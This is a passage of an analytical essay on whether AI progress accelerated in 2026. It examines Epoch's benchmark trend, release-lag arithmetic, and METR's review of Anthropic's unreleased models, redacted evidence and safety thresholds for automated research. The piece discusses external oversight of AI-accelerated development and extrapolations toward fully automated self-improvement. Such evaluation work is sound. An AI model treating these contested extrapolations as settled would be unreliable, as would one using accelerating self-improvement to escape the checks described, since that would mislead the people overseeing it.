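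He considered four causes. First, Mythos could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its rivals. Second, Mythos cost about five times as much to use, so Anthropic could have done an unusually large training run, and the company could not keep increasing compute at that rate. Third, models might be learning general skills for long tasks, in which case scores on such tasks would keep accelerating. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast.

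Todd thought the first two most plausible and argued against the last with a short calculation. Greenblatt estimated the true uplift at around 1.6 times, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast once compute and other inputs are counted. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift with Mythos, but they had built Mythos mostly with weaker models. In February they had estimated the uplift from Opus 4.6 at only about twofold.

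Todd also named results to watch over the next three months, and two were soon available. The first was whether the next one or two big releases would also be above the ECI trend. GPT-5.5 Pro in April was 1.6 points above Epoch's line and Fable 5 was half a point above, both well within the normal scatter. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were each about 2 points below it. The second was Mythos's time horizon at 80% success, which Todd expected to be around six hours. According to Naam, METR estimated three hours, half what Todd expected but more than twice Opus 4.6's 70 minutes. This left open whether performance was improving faster on long programming tasks than on other tasks.

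### What a steady line can rule out

The straight line is weaker evidence against a recent acceleration than against an earlier one. Suppose every leading developer doubled its pace from 14 to 28 points a year and always released models four months after finishing them. On 1 September 2026, the date of Epoch's data, the public would have had only models finished by 1 May. The table shows how far above the old trend the public score would then have been.

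| Start of the doubled pace | Months of it visible by 1 September 2026 | Points above the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 8 | 9.3 |
| January 2026 | 4 | 4.7 |
| March 2026 | 2 | 2.3 |
| June 2026 | 0 | 0 |

Epoch gives a 95% probability that the next record-setting model will score no more than about 5.5 points above the trend line. An industry-wide doubling in pace that began in September 2025 should have produced scores above that limit, but no score in the table comes close. A doubling that began in January 2026 could still look like a good run of releases, and one that began in June would not have reached the public yet. The public trend is therefore good evidence against a large acceleration in 2025, but it provides almost no evidence about the summer of 2026.

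Epoch's data also end two days before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Naam's conversion gives Astra a time horizon of about 11 hours. At 5 index points per doubling, Astra would score near 168, about 7 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The trend line had reached 165.3 by then, and the upper limit of the expected range was 170.8. Astra was therefore a strong release, but one model within that range doesn't establish a faster trend.

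The table assumes that all developers speed up together. If only one does, and it starts from behind, the change may not show at the frontier at all. Anthropic's best public model was about 3 points behind the record in September 2025 and 5 points behind in December, but by June 2026 it held the record. Anthropic's best public score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Fable 5 it rose by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. The ratio depends on the end point. Anthropic released nothing better over the rest of the summer, so measuring to 1 September lowers the second rate to about 17 points a year. Still, the public data contained a hint of acceleration at Anthropic that was not visible in the industry's straight-line trend.

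The acceleration of 2024 also doesn't show that AI was speeding up research. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that it came at least 18 months before programming models gave researchers much help. In his experience, that help began in autumn 2025, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. He thinks the acceleration came from developers scaling up new training methods from a very low starting point, which gives fast gains that become expensive to continue. Epoch similarly notes that models began to reason at length in the same few months that developers turned to more reinforcement learning and gave models more compute per question. People can evidently double the pace of progress without help from agents, so attributing a later doubling to agents would require separate evidence.

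### What this view predicted for late 2026

If outsiders were missing little, the best public score should have continued along Epoch's line. It would have been about 167.7 on 5 November 2026, when METR published its report on Anthropic, and 168.8 on 3 December, with a 90% range from 165.2 to 175.0. With a four-month release lag, the best internal model should have been about 5 points ahead of the best public one, and the gap should not have been growing.

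If this view is right, a leading developer's internal scores should also have improved at close to the old pace. Todd's calculation allows for an increase of about 1.2 times, and Greenblatt's forecast for at most 1.3. METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher, at 1.9, with a lower bound of 1.5. The research tasks that agents at OpenAI reliably complete without help should still have been well under an hour long, with no sharp rise in length after July.

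## How release delays hide or imitate an acceleration

A constant release delay does not change the slope of the public trend. But when developers start waiting longer to release models, public scores rise more slowly than the models improve, so the trend can stay straight even if progress is accelerating. When developers start waiting less, public scores rise faster than the models improve, so the trend can steepen without any acceleration.

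### Pace and lag in one formula

Let C(t) be the capability of a developer's best internal model at time t, P(t) the capability of its best public model, and L the release lag. The best public model today was the best internal model L ago, so

P(t) = C(t − L)

This assumes that the developer eventually releases its models in the order it finished them, without weakening them. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope of the public curve is

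P′(t) = C′(t − L) × (1 − L′)

where the prime marks a rate of change. C′(t − L) is how fast the developer's models were improving when it finished the one now on sale. L′ is how fast the lag is growing, in months per month, so 1 − L′ is how many months of the developer's progress reach the public in each calendar month. If the lag grows by half a month during March, the newest public model at the end of March is only half a month more recent than the newest one at the start, and the public gets half a month's progress.

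When the lag is constant, L′ is zero and the public sees progress at the same pace the developer had earlier. Between two releases, the model on sale gets a month older every month, so L′ is 1 and the public curve stays flat until it jumps at the next release. The formula is most useful for describing the trend across several releases.

### A doubling that outsiders can't see

Suppose a developer releases its models six months after finishing them, and its internal progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year on 1 January. Until 1 July it releases models that it finished before the change, so its public progress stays at 14 points a year. By then, the capability gap between its internal and public models has grown from 7 points to 14, because the developer now makes twice as much progress in six months. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes the same point in *Anthropic & OpenAI should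 release their secret internal models*, arguing that an unchanged delay leaves the public further behind as progress speeds up.

If the lag stays at six months, the public slope doubles on 1 July. But suppose the developer becomes more cautious that day, and the lag starts to grow by half a month each month. The public slope then stays at 28 × (1 − 0.5) = 14, the same as before, for as long as the lag keeps growing at this rate. After a year, the lag is 12 months and the gap is 28 points.

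| Date | Release lag | Best internal model | Best public model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, first year | 6 months | 157 | 150 | 7 |
| 1 July, first year | 6 months | 171 | 157 | 14 |
| 1 July, second year, if the lag stays the same | 6 months | 199 | 185 | 14 |
| 1 July, second year, if the lag grows | 12 months | 199 | 171 | 28 |

Someone who saw only the public scores in the last case would have measured a gain of exactly 14 points a year for 18 months, while the developer was improving its models twice as fast.

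The lag hides the acceleration this well only if it grows at the right rate and starts growing at the right time. If it grew by a quarter of a month each month, the public slope would rise to 21 and people would probably notice eventually. If it had started growing by half a month each month in January, when the developer was still releasing its older models, the public slope would have fallen to 7 for a year, and outsiders would have thought progress had halved.

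The lag also has to keep growing. After another year it would be 18 months, and few companies with close rivals could stay competitive selling models that old. If the developer held the lag at 12 months, the public slope would immediately rise to 28 points a year. At the doubled pace, a single three-month delay lowers public scores by 7 points, but it doesn't keep the slope from rising afterwards.

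### An acceleration that isn't there

If internal progress stays at 14 points a year while the release lag shrinks by half a month each month, public scores rise by 14 × 1.5, or 21 points a year, even though research has not sped up.

This false acceleration has a limit, because the lag can't fall below zero. If the lag started at six months, the acceleration would end after a year at the latest, and public scores would have risen 7 points more than usual, closing the original gap. If the lag fell only to three months, the acceleration would last half a year and add 3.5 points. In both cases, the slope would then return to 14 points a year.

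More frequent releases can have a similar effect even if each model waits just as long. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, three months after finishing it. The age of its newest public model then ranges from three to nine months and averages six. If the developer switches to releasing every two months, the age ranges from three to five months and averages four. On a chart that carries the best score forward from day to day, the public gains an average of two extra months of progress, or 2.3 points, during the switch. This is why Epoch AI also ran its test on smoothed data.

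### How long a real change takes to show

Even after faster models start to reach the public, it takes several releases to establish that the slope has changed. Each score has some error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points, so that is a reasonable figure for a simple calculation. If somebody fits a straight line to the releases since the suspected change, the 95% margin of error on its slope is

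margin = 1.96 × 2 / √(sum of (release date − average release date)²)

with dates in years. Three releases at intervals of three months have dates of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the average is 0.25. The squared differences add up to 0.125, the square root of that is about 0.35, and the margin is about 11 points a year. A measured slope of 28 could then be anything from 17 to 39, which is just enough to rule out the old slope of 14. The table repeats this for other periods, with a release every three months.

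| Time since the first faster model came out | Releases | Margin on the slope, points a year | Smallest measured speedup that rules out the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | ±22 | 2.6 times |
| 6 months | 3 | ±11 | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | 4 | ±7 | 1.5 times |
| 12 months | 5 | ±5 | 1.35 times |
| 18 months | 7 | ±3 | 1.2 times |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the observer knows the old slope exactly and knows when the change happened. A true speedup of the size in the last column would also go undetected about half the time, because the scores can be low by chance. A release every two months, roughly the rate at which the whole industry has set records, would only reduce the six-month margin from 11 points to 10.5, because the precision of a slope estimate depends mainly on how much time the data cover.

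The release lag adds to this. In the example, internal progress doubled on 1 January, the first faster model came out on 1 July, and outsiders could be reasonably sure of the change by the following January. A speedup of 1.2 times, about what Todd thought AI assistance could explain in spring 2026, would take two years to establish. METR had the scores of unreleased models, so it could estimate Anthropic's pace without waiting for releases.

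Epoch AI faced the same problem when it looked for an acceleration in the public data. It started each curve with at least four or five models, which means nine to twelve months of data for a developer that releases a model every three months. One of the curves was a straight line that could bend once, and the method kept the bend only if it improved the fit by more than a set penalty for the added complexity. This protects against false alarms, but a recent change reflected in only a few models is likely to go undetected at first.

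### How long developers have waited

Few developers publish the date they finished training a model, so most estimates of the release delay start from some other event. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. More training follows pretraining, so the delay between the end of all training and the release was shorter. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety work before the release, which accounts for most of those seven months.

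In January 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Two models had that name, so the lag between training and release was two to five months if he meant the one released in June 2024, or six to nine months if he meant the October 2024 update. He also did not say clearly whether he was counting from the end of pretraining or the end of all training.

Buck and Anders give OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, a release lag of ten months. They count from November 2023, when the research behind it already existed under the name Q*, but OpenAI may have finished the model itself much later.

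| Model | Starting point | General release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, early 2024 | June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| o1 | Project exists, November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| o3 | OpenAI publishes results, December 2024 | April 2025 | Almost 4 months |
| Claude Mythos | Ready but held back, February 2026 | June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | About 4 months |
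| Oldest of Anthropic's three unreleased models | End of training, July 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | OpenAI publishes its first proof, September 2026 | None by late November 2026 | At least 2.5 months |

Mythos has the best-documented dates of the recent models. In an October 2026 statement on X, quoted in Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Patel treats as the public counterpart of Mythos. But outsiders learned about Mythos much sooner. Buck and Anders note that Anthropic published test results a month after it deployed Mythos internally, and vetted security researchers had access from April.

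The lag for Mythos was one or two months if it ends when outsiders can read the scores, about two months if it ends with restricted access, and four months if it ends with general release. At 14 points a year, the choice of endpoint changes the estimated gap from about 1 point to almost 5. Comparisons between models have to use the same events for each. If GPT-4's lag were measured to its general release and Mythos's to the publication of its results, lags would seem to have shrunk from seven months to one, although ordinary customers waited four months for Mythos.

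METR's time horizons for early 2026 give a separate estimate of how far internal models were ahead of public ones. The horizons were about 12 hours for public models and probably at least 16 hours for internal ones. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, going from 12 to 16 hours takes about 54 days, so the best internal models were probably ahead by about two months or more.

The last two models in the table were still unreleased on the dates shown. The Indian Express gives July as the month in which Anthropic finished the first of its three unreleased models, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes OpenAI's mathematics model as still unreleased in late November. Leaving such models out makes lags look shorter than they are, just as a hospital would underestimate its waiting times if it counted only the patients it had already treated. GPT-6.1 Astra would never enter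 the average, because OpenAI cancelled its release. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If one of them was the model from July, its lag was also about four months.

### Delays that slow the research itself

Some of the delays that Anthropic announced in late 2026 come before a model is finished. The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) describes several of them. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. In the formula, this lowers C, the internal capability, and leaves L unchanged. The public score later falls behind its old path, but the gap between internal and public models doesn't widen.

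Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the effect of such waits in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They say the effect is so small because researchers keep using their previous best model, which is only slightly less capable.

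Such a rule makes lags harder to measure. A model's first use in capability research would come at least two weeks after its training ends, so a lag counted from first research use would be two weeks shorter, although customers would wait just as long. With a 90-day wait, customers could even get a model before the developer's own researchers may use it to build the next one. Patel proposes making this order compulsory by barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days.

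Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it begins, so the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay. But the share prospectus that Anthropic filed in October mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would have legal consequences, so the author believes that Anthropic postponed something. The objection applies equally to most of the lags in the table, which depend on dates that the developers chose to reveal.

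### Whether the waits are getting longer

Buck and Anders thought release lags had become shorter. Writing while Anthropic still had no plans to release Mythos, they argued that companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them because competition has grown. They thought OpenAI could probably no longer keep a leading model to itself for seven months. Buck guessed that working inside an AI company is as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the company employees he asked gave similar answers. But that figure covers everything useful for making AI go well, including safety methods and company politics, so it isn't a direct estimate of the release lag.

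They also expected the trend to reverse if one company pulled clearly ahead, because it would have less reason to hurry. By November 2026 there were some signs of longer waits, though for safety reasons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described staff who doubted that their companies could release their newest models. Business Today adds that OpenAI had introduced safety requirements that could slow its releases, and that Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a commercial cost. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic was already delaying the general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse. Patel expects the calendar lag to get much longer, partly because preparing a model for the public takes work that does not help the company's own research.

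The dates don't establish a trend in either direction. The longest waits in the table are from 2022 to 2024 and the known 2026 waits are shorter, which fits what Buck and Anders observed. But the waits are measured from different starting points, and the most recent ones had not ended. The case that waits have grown longer since the autumn depends mostly on announcements and employees' fears.

These figures are rough, but they show that quicker releases alone did not create the acceleration of 2024, when the public slope rose from 8 to 15 points a year. To produce that rise, the lag would have had to shrink by almost nine tenths of a month every month. Even a ten-month lag like o1's would have run out within a year, but the faster trend has lasted more than two. Quicker releases may still have added a few points.

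Longer release delays could have hidden more of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Suppose the company doubled its pace in October 2025 with a lag of four months. To keep its public scores on the old slope, the lag would have had to grow from February 2026, reaching eight months by October. Over the summer, the lag seems to have moved part of the way there. Fable 5 was Anthropic's best public model by index score until the end of August, and if it was about as old as Mythos, it was more than six months old by then. But Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 then came out within ten weeks, which probably shortened the lag again. Release delays can explain why part of Anthropic's progress didn't show publicly for a few months, but hiding a doubling for the whole year would have taken a much longer and steadier delay than the known dates suggest.

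## What METR found inside Anthropic

Release dates distort a developer's apparent pace when its release lag changes. METR avoided much of this problem in its study of Anthropic by dating models from when most of the company's employees got access to them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this puts models Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it did. METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's own publications had included some of this information since the spring.

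### What Anthropic's index showed in the spring

In spring 2026 Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of eight models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found that its best score had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, scored only about 1 point above the line, within the normal error.

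Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it didn't raise Anthropic's best score or directly affect the slope. Its score was also close to the old trend, which Anthropic would have been expected to beat again if its research had sped up. Mythos's advance may have been a one-off gain from size, since Todd infers from its higher price that it is about five times as large as Opus 4.7. But faster research could also have produced these two scores if Anthropic developed most of Opus 4.7 before its staff had Mythos to work with. The spring data couldn't distinguish a single jump from a steeper slope.

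Anthropic's own estimates then went up. In April it said its pace was well short of double. By September it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the technical document for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5.

### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic also reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about automated research. Part of that evidence was a survey of how employees used the models. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and added that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

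In the August edition, Anthropic described an internal model called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic did not plan to release it and saw signs that models were improving faster at automated research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Anthropic may have built Model 2 for specialised internal tasks, or may have considered it too dangerous to release or too useful to competitors. He also notes that the report described the situation on 15 July, a month before it came out.

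In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

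METR's objection is fair. On a trend of 13.6 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 0.4 points a year, far less than anyone can measure. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers would have taken it to mean that the company had good evidence against a doubling, when its estimate was close to 2 with a wide margin on both sides.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for faster research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration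 that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (comment reproduced by Mowshowitz).

### What METR could see

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff and met frequently with two researchers who, it believes, know more than anyone else at the company about how to measure the acceleration. It then submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication.

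Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the data, which included:

- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, along with sample tasks
- the history of algorithmic efficiency and model strength, in pretraining and in reinforcement learning
- figures on training compute and on what the company spent running agents
- headcount, and which employees had contributed to which advances
- lines of code, pull requests, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that agents had done on their own.

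This is much more than outsiders had seen before. The headcount and compute figures let METR consider causes other than AI, which nobody can do from a chart of benchmark scores.

METR's access still had limits. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so the models' scores are Anthropic's own measurements. Anthropic also withheld some information it considered too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capability and safety work midway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have been useful because a company can improve its models faster without any help from AI by moving compute from safety research to capability research.

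METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

### How much faster the models were improving

In its main analysis, METR compared the slope of Anthropic's AECI scores before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

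The table converts METR's figures and Anthropic's own into points a year, taking the spring trend of 13.6 as the old rate.

| Estimate | Speedup | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, technical document for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | 23 |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 26 (20 to 38) |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 | 19 |
| METR, range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 15 to 39 |
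| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | 27 (18 to 41) |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

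A hypothetical benchmark shows why this assumption matters. Suppose it has 100 tasks ordered by difficulty, and a company's best model solves 40 of them in the first year, 60 in the second and 80 in the third. The pace of progress hasn't changed if tasks 61 to 80 cover the same range of difficulty as tasks 41 to 60, but it has doubled if they cover twice the range. The scores are identical in both cases, so someone has to judge how wide a range of difficulty the hard tasks cover, and the scores alone give little help.

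The 1.4 figure comes from including models from all developers. Adding other companies' models can change the distances between Anthropic's own scores, because the index fits all the scores jointly. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two readings. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise is an artefact and the true speedup is smaller. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including their models distorts the result and 1.9 may be closer to the true speedup. The two readings differ by about 7 points a year, half the old rate.

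METR's overall judgement of an acceleration of about 2x rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project shared that judgement, and they wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. Almost every analysis points to some acceleration, but the public evidence for a doubling is much weaker than the headline figure of 1.9x suggests.

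### One jump or a lasting change

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. These models matter because they came after Mythos. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022, so Anthropic had kept a model internal before.

They make it possible to test whether Mythos was a single jump. The table shows how many points Anthropic's best model should have gained since the beginning of October 2025 in two cases. In the first, Anthropic's underlying pace never changed and Mythos added 5.8 points once. In the second, the pace has been 1.9 times the old one since the beginning of that October. The dates are approximate.

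| Model and date | One jump | Lasting speedup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, mid-February 2026 | 10.9 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| Model 2, mid-July 2026 | 16.6 | 20.5 | 3.9 |
| Model 3, early September 2026 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 5.4 |
| Model 4, early October 2026 | 19.4 | 25.8 | 6.4 |

If the AECI is about as precise as Epoch AI's index, a single model's score has a standard error of about 2 points. In February, then, nobody could have distinguished a one-time jump from a lasting change. By July the scores expected in the two cases differed by about twice the standard error, and by October by about three times. Three models in a row near the higher line would be very hard to explain as a single jump followed by ordinary progress. Brinsa reports that METR found the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

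This gives a more precise meaning to Wildeford's claim that one can see the acceleration only by counting internal models. By Infobae's account, the newest internal models raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9, which is less than 3 points a year. Anthropic's public models also sped up on Epoch's index until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but progress then paused for the rest of the summer, as one would expect after a single jump. The public data suggested an acceleration, and the internal models made it much harder to argue that it had already ended.

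A remaining weakness is that outsiders can rerun a benchmark on Fable 5 but not on Models 2, 3 and 4. If Anthropic tested its internal models with a better harness or more compute than it used for earlier ones, the recent slope would be too steep. METR saw sample tasks and what the agents spent on them, so it had some chance of noticing such a difference.

### How much of the speedup AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic may still have used far more compute in 2026 than in 2025, but compute growth at the previous rate would only have kept the index on its previous trend.

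This finding rules out one of the simplest explanations other than AI assistance. METR had also thought beforehand that a marked acceleration was unlikely, because progress depends so heavily on compute and each further improvement takes more work. Other inputs would probably have had to grow remarkably to make up for this, METR explains in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the opening of METR's report.

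AI assistance is the most obvious candidate for such an input, but a company can also hire more researchers, give them more processors for experiments, or discover a better training method. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It calls this judgement very uncertain, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times. A company can therefore reach a threshold of 2 if it applies to total pace, but miss it if it applies only to the part that AI caused.

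The guess is consistent with other estimates. If 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the labour-and-compute formula from the section on absorbed gains, this would require AI to have made Anthropic's researchers between 2.7 and 3.9 times as productive, depending on how much labour matters. Kwa had estimated an uplift of about 2.5 times from code output in the second quarter, counting only help with programming. Models improved considerably between then and October, so an uplift of about 3 is plausible. This doesn't confirm the 80%, because even with an uplift of 2, AI would account for between about a third and half of the acceleration under the same formula.

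METR also found that AI was mostly helping people with their research, not doing it alone. According to Bot Mutiny, models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Researchers described early signs that such contributions could come soon. The doubling therefore came while people still did or directed most of the important work.

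### Staff estimates of their own productivity

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions. The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

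If the figure of 12 were right for all research staff, then by the same formula Anthropic's models would have been improving 2.7 to 3.9 times as fast as before. METR's main estimate is 1.9 times, and the top of its broader range is 3. The gap probably means both that staff greatly overestimated the effect and that something else limited the company more than the formula assumes. People who vote in such a poll may be unusually keen on the tool.

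The votes may also count work that adds little. One researcher told METR that some experiments never got done when coding an idea took a day or two, and that staff now try far more ideas. Someone who finishes 12 times as many experiments this way will usually learn less from each, so her useful results rise by much less than 12 times.

The polls might still indicate change. If AI's real effect on productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, as the votes suggest, the formula would give a rise in Anthropic's pace of 32% to 46% within a few months. METR's 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, so it would include only part of such a recent rise. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates had increased further in recent months. But the votes could also have doubled because staff were impressed by a new model, and nobody has checked them against measured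 output.

### Whether anything will slow the progress

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, data, training compute and experiment compute. It saw no evidence that any of these would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It also saw no strongly diminishing returns, and concluded that there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration.

This is consistent with the view that bottlenecks absorb much of the gain. A shortage of processors can limit a twelvefold gain in personal productivity to a doubling of the company's pace without preventing the company from doubling its pace again. METR was asking whether anything would stop further progress, while the view about bottlenecks concerns how much of each gain is lost. Anthropic's figures suggest that a large part is lost but that the remainder is still big enough to matter.

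METR says it is not confident in its current view of the bottlenecks and may have missed important ones. Its understanding changed several times in eleven weeks as it received more detailed information, so further information could change it again. Anthropic redacted the details of the analysis, so nobody else can judge which conclusion the evidence favors.

Mowshowitz goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data on automated research that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. Both arguments assume that the recent trend continues. METR's finding gives no specific reason to expect the trend to stop, but that is weaker than evidence that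 it will continue.

### Reasons the estimate could be wrong

METR lists reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. One is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate were 16 points a year instead of 13.6, the recent 26 points would be a speedup of 1.6 times. Anthropic was 3 to 5 points behind the public record in late 2025 and held the record by June 2026, so some of its progress may have come from catching up with competitors, as Todd suggested when Mythos appeared. Over the year to October 2026, Anthropic gained about 12 points more than it would have at its earlier rate. If 3 of these came from catching up, the speedup would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.7.

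The AECI also consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on these may be faster than on research that takes judgement. METR therefore limits its main conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the result less precise but doesn't clearly bias it in one direction.

Other reasons, as reproduced by uncutnews.ch, suggest that METR's estimate is too low: some growth rates have risen further recently, Anthropic may automate more of its research, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world. The possibility of more automation is mostly a reason to expect faster progress later, so it has little bearing on the pace of the past year.

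### What Anthropic removed

METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could disclose whether a finding depended on redacted information. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

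Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it had a stronger case than the one it could publish. He may be right, because METR based its overall conclusion partly on the hidden evidence. But METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The full report might make a doubling more convincing, or it might leave other experts as divided as METR's team.

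Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the details could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that this would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is convincing for the details of training methods, which rivals could copy. It is less convincing for a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, because rivals would learn from it how fast Anthropic is moving but not how to keep up. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, which McCandlish acknowledged.

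METR has an interest in staying on good terms with the companies it studies, and it notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It criticised them anyway, and it also faulted the public version of the August report, so there is little sign that it softened its conclusions to please Anthropic. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested.

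McCandlish also promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands relative to its safety policy.

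## What OpenAI's own measurements show

Anthropic gave METR access to its data and then removed much of the evidence from METR's report. OpenAI measured its own research and published the results, first on 6 September 2026 and in more detail on 18 November. The November report covers the inputs to research, the process that turns them into better models, and the outputs.

### Inputs

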